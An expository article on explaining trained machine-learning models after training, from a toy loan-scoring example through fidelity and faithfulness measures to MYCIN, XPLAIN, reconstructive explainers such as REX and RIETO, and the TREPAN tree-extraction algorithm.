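# Explaining Black-Box Models from Their Inputs and Outputs After Training

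## Explaining a trained model from its inputs and outputs

Post hoc explanation means explaining a machine-learning model after it has been trained, using a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. In its most general form, this procedure, called the explainer, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It runs the model on a set of cases and summarizes the pattern in the results in a form people can read, such as a short rule or a number for each item of the input. The technique matters most to people who depend on models they cannot understand or are not allowed to inspect, such as borrowers, doctors, defendants, and auditors. Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, dates the field's rapid growth to around 2015, though its roots are much older.

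In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as a fixed function f that gives a prediction f(x) for an input x. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets from past data. A large model has billions of them. Each input consists of features, such as a person's age or a word in a text. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and an outsider can study the function through queries, each of which tries an input on it.

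### A loan score with three features

A toy lender will serve as a test case for several methods. Its model takes three yes-or-no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (a), high debt (d) and a missed payment (m). The formula is

score = 60 + 20a − 10d − 10m − 20dm

and the lender grants a loan at 60 or more. The last term comes into play only when an applicant has both high debt and a missed payment. Either one alone costs 10 points; together they cost 40.

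| Steady income (a) | High debt (d) | Missed payment (m) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | grant |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | grant |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | grant |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 | grant |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | refuse |

The applicant in the last row, who has a steady income, high debt and a missed payment, wants an explanation. The score is 40, so the lender refuses. An explainer has access to the table but not the formula. Eight queries cover every possible input to this model, but thirty yes-or-no features would make a table of more than a billion rows, so an explainer for a real model has to use a sample.

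### Black boxes and kinds of access

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that a risk score US courts use to estimate the chance of reoffending is secret but, judging by its documentation, not especially complicated. The paper also cites Burrell's earlier list of sources of opacity, which adds technical illiteracy, so a model that an engineer can understand may still be opaque to a judge.

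In post hoc work, "black box" can also refer more to the method than to the model, because the explainer ignores the internals even when someone could read them. The loan score is a black box only in this sense, since its formula fits on one line. Such methods are model-agnostic, meaning they can be used on any kind of model. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives their common recipe in four steps: sample data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions for the altered cases, and aggregate the results. The intervention, called perturbation, changes or removes part of an input to see how the output responds.

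That recipe assumes the explainer can query the model at will, but sometimes only a fixed record of past inputs and outputs is available. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, raised this difference but set it aside because too little had been written about it. The loan model shows why it matters. Suppose that in the lender's files everyone with high debt has also missed a payment, and nobody else has. The record then covers only four of the eight rows. "Refuse anyone with high debt" and "refuse anyone with a missed payment" both reproduce every decision in it, so the record can't be used to choose between them. Both rules are wrong, because an applicant with a steady income and only one of the two problems scores 70 and gets the loan. An explainer who could query the model would need only one query to refute each rule.

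Some methods explain a model without querying it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature attributions (numbers measuring how much each feature contributed to a prediction) from only the data and the recorded predictions. Such estimates have to rely on patterns in the data because the method can't observe how the model responds to new combinations of features.

At the other extreme, an explainer may have access to the model's internals, meaning its parameters and the intermediate results of each calculation. Outsiders rarely get these for commercial language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interfaces to most widely deployed language models offer at best the log-probabilities of a handful of likely next words, and that the Claude and GPT-5 families did not offer even those. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine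 Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a model's predictions from the opacity of the learning that produced the model, and argues that even complete access to the learning mechanism does not remove the opacity of the learning.

### Two tasks and their measures

In this approach, predicting and explaining are separate tasks. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its outputs closer to known answers, and engineers then measure accuracy, how often the predictions are correct, on cases they kept out of training. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual scores require only the predictions and the true answers. These scores therefore don't assess the reasons behind a prediction. One model trained to detect whales came to rely on artefacts in the audio files, and Molnar notes that this flaw did not lower its test performance.

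The explainer's target is the predictor, mistakes included. If the loan model turns away people who would have repaid, a good explanation has to describe those refusals as they are. Many explainers work by building a surrogate, a simple model trained to copy the black box's outputs, and the natural measure for a surrogate is fidelity. Guidotti and colleagues compute it exactly like accuracy, with the black box's outputs standing in for the truth. For a black box b, a surrogate c and true answers y:

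- accuracy of b = share of cases where b(x) = y
- fidelity of c = share of cases where c(x) = b(x)

The rule "grant a loan to anyone with a steady income" agrees with the loan model on six of the eight rows, a fidelity of 75 per cent. It gets the last row wrong, so although it describes the model fairly well overall, it gives the wrong decision for the applicant who asked.

This is why the scope of an explanation needs stating. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs, and a local explanation covers one prediction. Fidelity can be measured at either scope. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists some measures that compare the surrogate with the black box over a whole dataset and others that compare them only near one input. In the loan table, a missed payment lowers the score by 20 points on average over the four pairs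 of applicants who differ in nothing else. The difference is 30 points for the refused applicant, because of the debt, and 10 for anyone without high debt. The average is correct for the model but fits no single applicant, so it can be the wrong figure to report. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) generalises the point by treating post hoc explanations as statistics of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a sample.

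Faithfulness is a harder test than fidelity because it requires an explanation to correctly report what the model relies on. The rule "refuse anyone with high debt" had perfect fidelity on the lender's four-row record but still misdescribed the model. Rudin warns that an explanation model can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features.

Chlenski and colleagues measured a gap of this kind between language models. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions and compared how strongly each leaned towards yes or no. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far each deletion shifted the answer. Median agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. Models that agree on an answer often disagree on which sentences affect it. Some of the gap reflects easy agreement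 on the answers, because it narrowed when the researchers separated the questions by correct answer, and reversed where both models answered correctly. The figures are a stronger reason to test a stand-in model before relying on it than to dismiss all stand-ins.

An explanation also has to be useful to somebody. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish the model's predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model learned), and relevancy, which they define relative to a particular audience. A patient and a biologist may need different accounts of the same model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, divides the human side into plausibility (whether the explanation seems coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps the user reach a goal). Explanations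 are dangerous when they are plausible but misrepresent the model.

The opposite failure is a valid explanation that people cannot read. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) looked at standard attribution charts for text in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. The numbers were valid, but the plotting software put letters in the wrong order or broke them apart, which can leave readers unable to tell which word an attribution belongs to. When Zia and Malik ran text-recognition software over the labels, the character error rates were between 82 and 98 per cent.

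### Why explanation usually comes second

The simplest reason to explain a model after training is that training optimizes only for prediction. An engineer who also wants an understandable model has to decide what counts as understandable and constrain the model accordingly. Murdoch and colleagues note that such constraints can lower predictive accuracy, whereas post hoc analysis does not change it. The statistician Leo Breiman advised, "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why."

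A trained model is also easier to study because its parameters no longer change. An explanation produced during training may be out of date within a few steps. Once training is over, two people can check each other's work by sending the model the same queries.

The person who needs an explanation often did not build the model and has no say in how its maker trains it. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, point out that perturbation methods work even on vendors' closed models because they need neither parameters nor gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to small changes). For example, a hospital can mask part of a tissue image and observe whether the diagnosis changes. Even a model's owner may prefer explaining the model after training, because retraining a large model costs money and produces a different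 model that needs testing again. With a separate explainer, the owner can change the form of the explanation without changing the predictor. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, cite this flexibility in arguing for separating the two.

A model does not have to be trained first and explained afterwards. Lipton describes a recommender system by McAuley and Leskovec that learned to predict users' ratings and model the text of their reviews together, with training alternating between the two. The topics it found in the reviews were then used to explain its recommendations. In pathology, Innani and colleagues describe models that first predict concepts a pathologist would recognise and then derive the diagnosis from them, so the explanation is a stage of the prediction. A model simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly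 may need no explainer, and Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such interpretable models.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The refused applicant can learn from the table that the missed payment made a difference of 30 points. The table describes only the lender's model, so it doesn't show whether missed payments lead to defaults or whether this applicant would have repaid.

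Statisticians have their own form of this distinction. In Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, "explaining" means causal explanation: a researcher has a theory that one thing causes another and uses a statistical model to test it. Predictive modelling uses data to forecast new cases. The two differ in four ways. An explanatory model stands for causes, a predictive one for associations. Theory dictates the form of the first, while the data often dictate the form of the second. Explanatory work looks back to test hypotheses already on the table, and predictive work looks forward to cases nobody has seen. The last difference concerns error. For a new case with value x, the expected squared error of a fitted model f̂ is

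expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

The first term is noise that no model removes. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, and the final term, variance, is the error from estimating the model on a limited sample. Explanatory modelling aims to minimise bias to get the theory right. Predictive modelling aims to minimise bias and variance together, so a somewhat wrong model may be preferable if it is more stable from sample to sample. Shmueli shows that the wrong model can sometimes predict better than the correct one.

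The choice of features also depends on whether the goal is to explain an outcome or to forecast it. The barrel a wine is aged in helps explain how the wine turned out, but a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine cannot use it. A perfectly faithful explanation of that forecasting model would therefore correctly leave out the barrel.

Post hoc explanation therefore differs from explanation in Shmueli's sense, because it explains the predictive model, whether or not that model reflects causes. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares how well surrogates match a model with how well they predict real outcomes. In one experiment, a neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, meaning that its predictions accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in costs. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92, measured as its R² against the network's predictions.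 Its R² against the real costs was only 0.67, below the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data. That shortfall is surprisingly large, since the best linear copy of an accurate network should usually be close to the best linear model of the data, and it comes from a single dataset. But in a second experiment, on Californian house prices, fidelity was also a poor guide to how well the surrogate predicted outcomes relative to the network. Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80 per cent of the income range and tested it there and on the top tenth. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both, yet the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better than it at the top.

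The right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses loan applicants as an example of people who need an explanation that is true to the model, because they want to know why it made its prediction. For them, the method that perturbs features without regard to their correlations was better at finding changes that would move the score. For a model of biological data, where researchers wanted to find the underlying causes, a method that respects the correlations recovered more of the true features. The two goals conflict because real features are correlated. Changing an applicant's debt while holding everything else fixed is a fair test of the lender's formula, even if borrowers with the resulting combination of features are rare.

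## Expert systems that solved a problem first and explained it separately

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to problems such as diagnosing an infection. Anyone who knew the notation could read the rules in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, but users still had trouble following the systems. By the end of the 1980s, some researchers had concluded that explaining an answer was a different problem from finding it and needed its own problem-solver.

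### "Why" and "how" in MYCIN

MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. It reasoned backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify it and tried to confirm each rule's conditions, which became new goals. If it had no rule for a condition, it prompted the doctor for the information.

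*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the history tree, a record that MYCIN kept as it worked. Each node held one goal, the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried, and why any of those rules had failed. To explain itself, MYCIN looked up the relevant part of the tree and translated the rules there into English. The translation was manageable because the programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic elements.

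Rule 037, slightly reworded, looks like this:

- IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen,
- AND the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
- THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly to believe a conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. In one consultation, MYCIN had established the three facts about the organism, and its next question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN explained that the answer would help determine the organism's category, then listed the three established conditions, the one still unknown and the conclusions that would follow. When the doctor typed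 WHY again, MYCIN moved one level up the tree and explained that it needed the category for Rule 003, which would help identify the organism.

The HOW command moved down the tree to show where a fact came from. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had reached its conclusion about the organism's use of oxygen, the program cited Rule 027 and the certainty factors that rule had produced. For the stain, it cited the doctor's own answer to question 11.

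These answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because every step in them was a step the program had taken. They were also narrow. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN answered WHY with the rule that needed a fact and the goal that rule served. It could not answer a doctor who wanted to know why the rule was true.

### What a trace leaves out

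Rule traces started as a tool for programmers. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) reports that, to help with debugging, the original MYCIN could print the rule it was considering, and that the WHY and HOW commands grew out of this feature. An engineer looking for a faulty rule wants this information, but it is usually not what a doctor wants when deciding whether to trust a prescription.

Clancey encountered the difference when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule rejects the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug accumulates in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rules don't include this reason. MYCIN could therefore cite the rule but not justify it. It also couldn't explain why it considered meningitis before asking whether an infection was bacterial. Whoever wrote the rule had put the conditions in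 that order without recording why. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order they had been entered into the system, which had no medical basis.

A trace can also contain too much detail. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives an example from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped doctors set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. To explain how it handled a patient's thyroid condition, the program listed steps such as adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps were bookkeeping, and they only implied the medically important fact that the program was about to lower the dose.

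### XPLAIN: recording the reasons behind the program

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows try the digitalis program and answered their questions in person. One user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program's explanation routines could not have given that answer. Its programmers had used such knowledge to write the code, but the code ran without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

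Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the advisory program and keep a record of its reasons. The automatic programmer worked from two sources. One was a model of medical facts, mostly about causes: for example, low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and so can too much digitalis. The other was a set of general principles for treatment. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity had three parts:

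- **Goal:** anticipate toxicity.
- **Rationale:** look for a finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has that finding, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it.

The automatic programmer searched the medical model for findings that fitted the rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both did, so it wrote a dose check for each. It kept breaking goals into smaller ones until it reached basic operations, and saved the whole tree of goals.

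When a doctor later asked why the program needed a potassium level, XPLAIN traced the question back through that tree. It stated the goal, then the causal facts that had matched the rationale, then the resulting dose reduction. If the doctor then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium. The old program's answer to the calcium question had only listed its current goals: begin therapy, check sensitivities, check calcium.

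This is an improvement, but it has to begin before the program is written. XPLAIN can't recover the reasons behind rules already written by hand. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers were slow to adopt Explainable Expert Systems, a later framework similar to XPLAIN. It required them to write down abstract knowledge that didn't help the system do its main job, so they had little reason to do the extra work.

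### Reconstructive explanation

Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, proposed leaving the expert system alone and building a second problem-solver to explain its results. They developed the idea in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). A good explanation, Wick and Thompson argue, often has to reorganise the original reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe how their prototype, REX, went about it:

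1. The expert system solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects which clues to pass on.
3. The explainer uses its own knowledge of the subject to find concepts that connect and justify those clues.
4. Another module turns the result into English.

REX differs from MYCIN in the third step. After the expert system has reached its conclusion, the explainer looks for a causal path from the data to that conclusion. The path can include facts that the expert system never used. In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes read the 1989 proposal as requiring an explainer that can solve the original problem by itself, and they remark that the explainer's account might not reflect the system's reasoning at all.

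*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes RIETO, a German system that adapted Wick and Thompson's approach to plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. REX could stay close to the expert system's trace or depart from it, depending on the audience, but RIETO ignored the trace. It needed only the description of the part, the finished plan and a knowledge base that linked each rule to the textbook passage or expert remark behind it.

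Suppose a user asks why a plan for rough-cutting cast iron sets the cutting speed at 500. RIETO first collects every rule with a conclusion about cutting speed, including rules that recommend other speeds. It discards those that don't apply to this part, then checks the rest against the plan. One of them recommends a speed below 800 and a feed (how far the tool advances per turn) below 0.8 millimetres, to limit tool wear. If the plan's feed is 0.6, the rule supports the plan and RIETO can cite it. If the feed is 0.9, RIETO rejects the rule even though the speed complies, because citing it would imply that it supports a plan that exceeds its feed limit. If several rules remain, RIETO chooses the one most specific to the case.

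The user can keep asking questions. In a sample session, someone asked why the plan called for a cutting insert of size 15. RIETO gave a rule recommending that size for a certain kind of cut, then the reason for the rule, then the title of the textbook it came from. If a user proposed a different value, RIETO compared the arguments for both and could conclude that the user's was better. It is unusual for an explainer to be able to reject a choice made by the system it explains. RIETO can do so because it evaluates the plan instead of retracing how the planner made it.

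### Line of reasoning and line of explanation

In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) distinguishes the line of reasoning, the path the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, the path the explainer presents. MYCIN's explanations were taken from its line of reasoning, but in reconstruction the two lines can differ.

The toy lender shows the difference. Its line of reasoning for the refused applicant is arithmetic: 60 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 20 = 40, which is below 60. An explainer with a textbook on credit might instead explain that high debt takes up much of the applicant's income, the missed payment suggests that too little is left over, and another loan would therefore be hard to repay. Most applicants would find that more informative than the sum, but the formula contains nothing about how much income is left over.

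Wick defends the divergence by comparing it with how human experts explain their solutions. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as what textbooks teach. This may be why human explanations are so good, but it is also a reason for caution, because people who fill gaps this way can fluently describe reasoning that never took place.

### The 1993 workshop

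Researchers debated how explanation should relate to problem solving at a workshop of the 1993 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Wick's summary describes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Separate | The system solves the problem, then an explainer communicates the result to the user. |
| Consulted along the way | The system produces or uses explanations while it works, for example to simulate the effects of alternative decisions, but keeps its overall strategy. |
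| Able to redirect the work | An explanation can make the system change strategy, for example when a user's account of the problem shows that another approach fits better. |

Reconstruction can help with explanation, problem solving and learning. With a separate explainer, engineers can choose a reasoning method for its performance and have the explainer present a simpler one to users. During problem solving, a system could assign more confidence to a hypothesis if the explainer found several independent ways of reaching it. Trying to justify a rule that the system had learned from experience might also expose exceptions, much as people notice mistakes while describing their work to a colleague.

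The participants concluded that explanation is as primary a task as solving the problem. Wick calls this the revolutionary result, because the question had caused heated arguments at workshops in 1988 and 1990. Wick was one of the idea's main advocates, and the article gives a personal view of the meeting, so it is better evidence that the idea had gained support than that it was right.

### Does reconstruction deceive the user?

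Kühn and Birk raise this objection to their own system and accept it for developers, who need a trace to check how the program works. They argue that end users mainly need to know whether the answer is good. An explainer that concentrates on one detail of a plan can use knowledge that the planner had to ignore in order to finish, so it may assess that detail better than the planner did. On this view, users need the explainer's preferred solution to be close to the best one, and a faithful trace of a poor plan would only lend support to that plan.

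The argument works well for lathe operators, who can try the plan on the metal. It rests on an assumption that Kühn and Birk find reasonable but did not test, and because RIETO uses the same knowledge base as the planner, an error there can affect both. The argument is much weaker for the refused borrower, who wants to know what this lender's model did. Suppose the lender had secretly added a deduction for living in certain neighbourhoods. An explainer working from a credit textbook could still give a sensible explanation based on debt and missed payments, and the applicant would have no hint of the real reason. Language models that state reasons for their own answers raise a similar worry.

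Southwick's useful test of an explanation is whether it lets users act on a conclusion or refute it. Some explanations make people comfortable with a result without giving them the means to challenge it, and an explanation reconstructed to suit its audience could easily do that.

Barzilay and colleagues also raise a practical objection, that a reconstructive explainer has to repeat much of the expert system's work, such as finding causal chains. In their design for a program that recommended computer security measures, a communication specialist built a second representation of the subject only for explanation, and the expert system filled it in while reasoning. Internally, the program recorded a defence as a relation among five things, including its location and the damage that could defeat it. The version for explanation kept only the link between a defence and the damage it prevents. The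 explanations stayed connected to the actual reasoning without burdening users with its details.

None of these methods became standard. Lacave and Diez found in 2004 that real applications rarely used them, and that most expert systems at the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

Reconstructive explainers worked from different information than most later post hoc methods. REX had knowledge of the subject and part of the trace, and RIETO had the planner's entire knowledge base. Neither relied on changing the inputs and observing how the output changed. An explainer that has only inputs and outputs can find that the missed payment lowered the refused applicant's score by 30 points, and it could detect a hidden neighbourhood deduction by changing the address. It cannot explain why a missed payment should count against anyone, which is the kind of question XPLAIN and REX were designed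 to answer.

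## TREPAN: a decision tree learned by questioning a neural network

A trained neural network computes its answer from hundreds or thousands of numerical weights, by way of intermediate values called hidden units. It has no written rules or history tree that could explain the answer. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) explains that inspecting the hidden units seldom helps, because networks often spread one recognisable concept across many units, and each unit contributes to several concepts.

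In 1995, Craven and Shavlik presented the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Without examining the network's individual units, TREPAN runs the trained network on many inputs and learns a decision tree, a flowchart of tests ending in predictions, that imitates its outputs. The name stands for "trees parroting networks". The tree is a global surrogate, covering all inputs, whereas some later methods fit a surrogate around a single case.

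### From searching for rules to learning them

Most earlier methods looked for rules inside the network. Craven gives an example network with five yes-or-no inputs, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The network adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, subtracts 9 and outputs yes if the result is above zero. One exact rule is that the network outputs yes whenever the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, because the result is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever the other two inputs are.

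Finding all such rules becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off or ignore it, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 206 trillion for thirty inputs. Many methods reduced the search by writing rules for one hidden unit at a time and treating each unit as either on or off. But units in real networks often take values in between, and the rule sets tended to be too long to read. Some methods also required a special kind of training, so they couldn't explain a finished model that had been trained without it.

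Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, had already proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search. A learning program needs examples labeled with the right answers. These are usually scarce. Finding out whether a patient has heart disease, for example, takes a medical examination. But when the program is learning to predict the network's output, that output is the right answer by definition, and getting it takes one query.

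### How the tree grows

TREPAN starts by running the network on its training examples and replacing the true answers with the network's. It then works much like an ordinary tree-learning program, which splits the examples into groups by some feature and keeps splitting until each group has mostly one answer. Such a program runs short of examples as it keeps splitting. With 273 patients, three levels of even splits leave about 34 in each group for choosing the next split.

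TREPAN makes up the shortage with invented cases. Before choosing a split, it gathers at least 1,000 cases at that point in the tree, counting the training examples that reached it. It builds each new case one feature at a time, drawing each value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. For categories it uses the observed frequencies, and for a measurement such as age it uses a smooth curve fitted to the observed values. Each new case must also pass every test on the path to that point, and the network then labels it.

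Most tree programs finish one branch before starting another. TREPAN instead expands the node, or branching point, with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and TREPAN measures fidelity on those cases alone. A node that receives 40 per cent of cases and has 90 per cent fidelity scores 0.04. One that receives 10 per cent and has 50 per cent fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. In Craven's later tests, this ordering gave about the same fidelity as growing the tree one level at a time. Its main benefit was finer control over the size of the tree.

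Each split tests whether at least m of n conditions hold. To build one, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It continues as long as each addition makes the split better at separating inputs that the network classifies differently.

A node stops growing when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the cases there get the same answer from the network. In the 1995 experiments, it had to be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of them did. Craven derives how many cases this takes if they all agree:

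cases needed = z²(1 − ε) / ε

Here ε is the tolerated share of exceptions, 0.05, and z is 1.645, the value of the normal distribution for 95 per cent confidence. The result is 52 cases. The tree also stops growing at a size limit the user chooses, which was 15 splits in these experiments.

### The loan model in one split

Suppose TREPAN queries the toy lender and all eight kinds of applicant turn up equally often. The lender accepts three of the four kinds with a steady income and one of the four without. Information gain, which here runs from 0 for a useless split to 1 for a perfect one, is 0.19 for that test, and the other two features do equally well. Adding a condition gives "at least 1 of steady income, no high debt", with a gain of 0.31. Adding another and raising the threshold gives:

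grant if at least 2 of these hold: steady income, no high debt, no missed payment

This split has a gain of 1. It matches all eight decisions, so the tree is finished. A tree that tests one feature at a time would need five splits to do the same.

The refused applicant meets only one of the three conditions and can see that one more would have been enough. But the rule doesn't contain the score formula, so it doesn't show that high debt and a missed payment lower the score more together than separately, or how close anyone came to the pass mark. If the lender raised that mark from 60 to 70, the formula would still give the right scores, but the rule would wrongly accept an applicant with no steady income, no high debt and no missed payment, who scores exactly 60. TREPAN could not recover the formula because it learned only from the decisions, and many formulas produce the same eight decisions.

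### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks:

- diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients
- recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, in 468 sequences
- recognising protein-coding regions in 20,000 DNA sequences
- predicting the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes, leaving out one vote to make the task harder

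The experiments used ten-fold cross-validation for three of the tasks: the data were split into ten parts, and each part served once as the test set after training on the other nine. The protein-coding task used four parts. Two other programs learned trees directly from the true answers: C4.5, a standard program that tests one feature per split, and ID2-of-3, which uses the same kind of split as TREPAN.

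| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

The networks were the most accurate on every task, and TREPAN came second. Its lead over both tree programs was statistically significant on every task except promoters. Its trees were also small, averaging between 9 and 12 splits, while C4.5 used 155 on the protein-coding task.

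These tasks favoured the approach. Craven reports choosing problems on which networks predict better than ordinary trees, since on other problems there is little reason to use a network and then explain it. In a rerun on six tasks, an improved ID2-of-3 beat TREPAN only at predicting the stress in English words (85.3 to 83.9 per cent). Craven attributes most of the gap to the size limit on TREPAN's trees.

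### Why the copy beat trees trained on the truth

It seems odd that a tree trained on the network's predictions, including the wrong ones, is more accurate than trees trained on the true labels. The form of the splits can't be the whole reason, because ID2-of-3 used the same form.

TREPAN's advantage over the other programs comes partly from the invented cases. When Craven removed them, fidelity clearly fell on heart disease and promoters, where real examples were few, but hardly changed on the protein-coding task, which had plenty. TREPAN still beat the other programs on that task, so the network's labels probably help too. Some patients fall ill, or stay well, for reasons that none of the recorded features capture, and a tree trained on true diagnoses can waste splits on these patients. A well-trained network smooths out much of this noise, which leaves a more regular pattern for the tree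 to copy.

### What the disagreements mean for a user

On heart disease, the tree's diagnosis differed from the network's for 5.9 per cent of patients, so the tree cannot explain the network's diagnosis for those patients.

The tree's diagnosis may still be correct when it differs from the network's. With only two possible answers, one model must be right whenever they disagree. Since the network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate overall, the 5.9 per cent of cases where they disagreed must consist of about 4.3 per cent where the network was right and 1.6 per cent where the tree was. On promoters, the tree matched the truth more often (87.6 per cent) than it matched the network (85.7 per cent), so it is a decent predictor but a mediocre guide to the network. Anyone explaining a particular case can run both models and discard the tree's explanation if their answers differ, although the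 models may also reach the same answer in different ways.

The tree and the network also seem to disagree mostly when the network's output is close to the line between two answers. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had trained to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with four splits agreed with the network about 90 per cent of the time on whether a lift should stop or continue. In most of the cases where they disagreed, the network had rated the two actions almost equally. Craven also tested a network that predicted changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree agreed with it on whether the rate would rise or fall only about 80 per cent of the time, however many splits TREPAN added. Yet trading on the tree's predictions gave much the same profits as trading on the network's. Craven attributes this to the many network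 predictions that were close to zero, where a tiny difference reverses the direction.

Near-ties matter a great deal in lending, even though they hardly matter when a lift could just as well stop or go on. Applicants just below the pass mark have the most reason to ask for an explanation, and a surrogate may be least reliable for them.

### Invented cases that could not occur

Drawing each feature separately lets TREPAN test combinations that are missing from the data. In the lender's four-row record, high debt and missed payments always occurred together. TREPAN would invent applicants with only one of the two, and the lender's model would decide their cases. Researchers who have only the recorded outputs of a secret model cannot test new cases this way.

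But if the two problems always occur together, no real applicant is like the invented ones. Splits that describe how the model treats them count toward the tree's size limit, leaving fewer splits for real applicants.

Craven tested TREPAN on data about faults in local telephone lines, where many features depend on one another. The black box was an ensemble of 20 networks whose predictions are combined. TREPAN's fidelity was 89.3 per cent with invented cases and over 95 per cent without them. Drawing values uniformly from each feature's range, without using the data, was even worse on this task and two others. TREPAN re-estimates the distributions further down the tree to account for dependencies, but this made almost no difference on any of the six tasks. Craven suggests building known dependencies into the sampling, which requires someone who knows the subject.

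### Trees that are hard to read

Craven and Shavlik judged readability by counting splits and conditions, and did not test the trees on readers. A tree with few splits can still be hard to understand. One of Craven's protein-coding trees has only two, but the first requires at least 11 of 13 conditions and the second at least 14 of 28. There are more than 150 million ways to meet the second, so few biologists would learn much from it.

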